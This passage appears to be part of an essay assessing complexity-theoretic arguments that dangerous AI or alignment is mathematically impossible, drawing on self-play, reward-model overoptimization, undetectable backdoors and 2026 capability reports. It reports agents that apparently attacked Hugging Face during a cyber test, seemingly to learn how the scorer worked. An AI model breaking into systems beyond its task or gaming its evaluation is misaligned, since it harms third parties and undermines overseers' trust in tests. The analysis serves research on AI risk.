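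The best support for this reply comes from systems that got good at something by means other than imitation. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of Go. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search procedure used its suggestions to look ahead and usually found better moves. The researchers trained the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the actual winner, then repeated the cycle over 4.9 million games that the program played against itself. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

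Silver and colleagues also trained a network to copy the moves of human experts. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

Games are narrow, and van Rooij and colleagues exclude chess from their theorem. But rewarding answers that a computer can check also works on more open tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a language model that had only learned to continue text. The developers rewarded it for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems, without showing it worked solutions. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from about 16% to over 70%. Much of the model's ability came from imitating human writing, but the improvement came from rewarding checked answers.

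Search can find methods that no sample of human behaviour contains. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. It found a new way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, down from the 49 needed by a 1969 method.

All three approaches need a fast and reliable check on success. A computer can check who won a game or whether a program runs, but not whether a plan to mislead a government would work. Playing against itself also prepares a program badly for tasks that depend on people's cooperation, because it can settle on conventions that people do not share. In 2022 researchers at Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate alliances. To avoid this problem, they used records of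 about 125,000 games between people and penalised Cicero for straying too far from human-like play. It then finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game in an online league.

A system that harms people by manipulating them may first have to learn something from people. The theorem would offer some protection if that learning were intractable, but it was quite feasible for Cicero.

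### What developers reported in 2026

Breaking into computers suits these methods because an attempt clearly works or fails. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework for dangerous capabilities. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

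A sceptic could dismiss these judgements as advertising, since companies made them about their own products. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is harder to dismiss. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during a test of their cyber abilities. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked.

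These cases are weak evidence about extinction, which is far more severe than a break-in, but they are good evidence that a system can do damage without being human-like. The agents never had to pass for people, and a low score on a test of human-likeness would not have meant they were harmless.

### If human values were unlearnable too

If human judgement really could not be learned from data, there would be a serious obstacle to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. In the terms of the hardness results, each situation could be a proposed action and each behaviour a person's verdict on it. A method that learned human values well enough to predict the verdicts would have learned part of human judgement. Engineers could still use mechanical checkers to make systems better at mathematics or at breaking into computers, but they could not teach those systems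 to pursue what people want, because no mechanical checker can test whether people would approve of an outcome.

Nobody seems to have published this argument with the Ingenia Theorem as its premise. *The Complexity Cliff* comes close, since it argues that P ≠ NP limits AGI and also prevents the main methods of alignment from working.

The hardness results do not by themselves show that dangerous AI is hard to learn, because a special case of a hard problem can be easy, as 2-SAT is for SAT. Predicting whether someone will approve of an action looks much easier than predicting what they will write about it.

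Models can also learn to predict people's judgments to a useful degree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It was right about 70% of the time for people whose ratings it had never seen, compared with 50% for guessing. The raters agreed with one another only 73% to 77% of the time.

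Good average accuracy is less reassuring here than it was for imitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) tested what happens when developers train a system to score well with such a predictor, using a larger model to stand in for people's real preferences. At first the system's answers improved by the larger model's standard. With more training, the predictor's scores kept rising while the larger model's scores fell, because training had found answers that the predictor scored too highly. A mistake that barely affects average accuracy matters a lot when training steers the system towards it.

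Learning values from behaviour also faces a limit that is not computational. Someone who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person's goals from their skill at pursuing them, and that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. People infer each other's goals by making assumptions, for example that others usually try to get what they want. Engineers can build similar assumptions into a system, though nobody knows how to state them exactly. Even a system that knew precisely what people valued might not pursue it, just as a confidence trickster can know what victims want without trying to help them get it.

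### Complexity arguments about alignment

Several writers argue directly that alignment faces mathematical barriers. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* collects arguments from several fields that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled", but such a system might still be controllable enough. *The Complexity Cliff* argues that interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) fails because it is NP-hard, which is again a claim about the worst-case network. It also treats NP-completeness as a reason why an AGI could not verify its own reasoning. This gets the definition backwards, because solutions to problems in NP can be checked quickly.

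Yao (2025) makes the most ambitious case in *The Alignment Trap*. Unlike van Rooij and colleagues, Yao assumes that capability will keep growing, and claims to prove that safety cannot keep up. The central argument is that engineers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for behaving well, yet teaching a system to be safe requires examples that only such a list could supply. If this argument worked, it would also show that no network could learn to recognise photographs, since nobody can list the rules for that either. Guerzhoy objected to the Ingenia proof on similar grounds.

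One of Yao's theorems is about checking whether a system is safe, rather than training it. A policy is a rule that gives an output for every input, and Yao turns any logical formula into a policy that is safe on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The formula "x or not-y" is false only when x is false and y is true, so its policy is unsafe on one input in four. The policy for "x or not-x" is safe on every input. A fast way to check whether any given policy is always safe would therefore also quickly determine whether any given formula is always true, which would imply P = NP.

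This result takes the worst case over inputs, because it counts a policy as unsafe if even one input leads to harm. Yao states this standard as an assumption and defends it on the grounds that capable systems are optimisers, which seek out edge cases, and that one failure could be catastrophic. The findings of Gao and colleagues make that defence reasonable. But the theorem also takes the worst case over policies, which the defence does not justify. Developers need to verify only the system they mean to use, and they can choose a design that is easy to check. As with the Ingenia Theorem, the proof shows that some instances are hard, but not that the relevant one is.

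Yao also says that the barrier applies to realistic standards, such as one failure in a billion, but Yao's own formula implies otherwise. In the formula, verification is hard below a failure rate of roughly 2 to the power of −cm, where m measures how expressive the system is and c is a constant. If c is 1 and m is 100, this threshold is about 10⁻³⁰. The threshold falls as systems grow more expressive, so the theorem proves nothing about a standard of one in a billion for a sufficiently expressive system. About 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would show, with 99% confidence, that the rate is below one in a billion.

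According to another theorem, safe policies have measure zero, so a randomly chosen policy has no chance of being safe. The proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe policies being infinitely thin, but the set of safe policies can still have positive measure, just as a country has an area although its border has none. Yao's own experiment also fits badly with the theorem, since 186 of 50,000 random policies of a simple kind (0.372%) met the safety threshold. A further argument is that only a tiny fraction of all possible behaviours are safe. However, only a tiny fraction can add by the same count, and training does not pick behaviours at random.

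Random tests would not catch a deliberately hidden fault, and cryptography gives a better argument for this than Yao's reduction from formulas. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a model a secret trigger that no feasible amount of testing on inputs will reveal. Yao uses a similar construction. Such a trigger is a serious problem for anyone who buys a model from an untrusted supplier, but the proof assumes a trainer who plants it, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces one.

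Yao ends with three options: limit capability to what people can verify, accept the risk, or develop systems that are safe by construction. Limiting capability and building in safety both mean choosing a system that is easy to check, and the worst-case theorem about verification does not show that developers will fail to find one.
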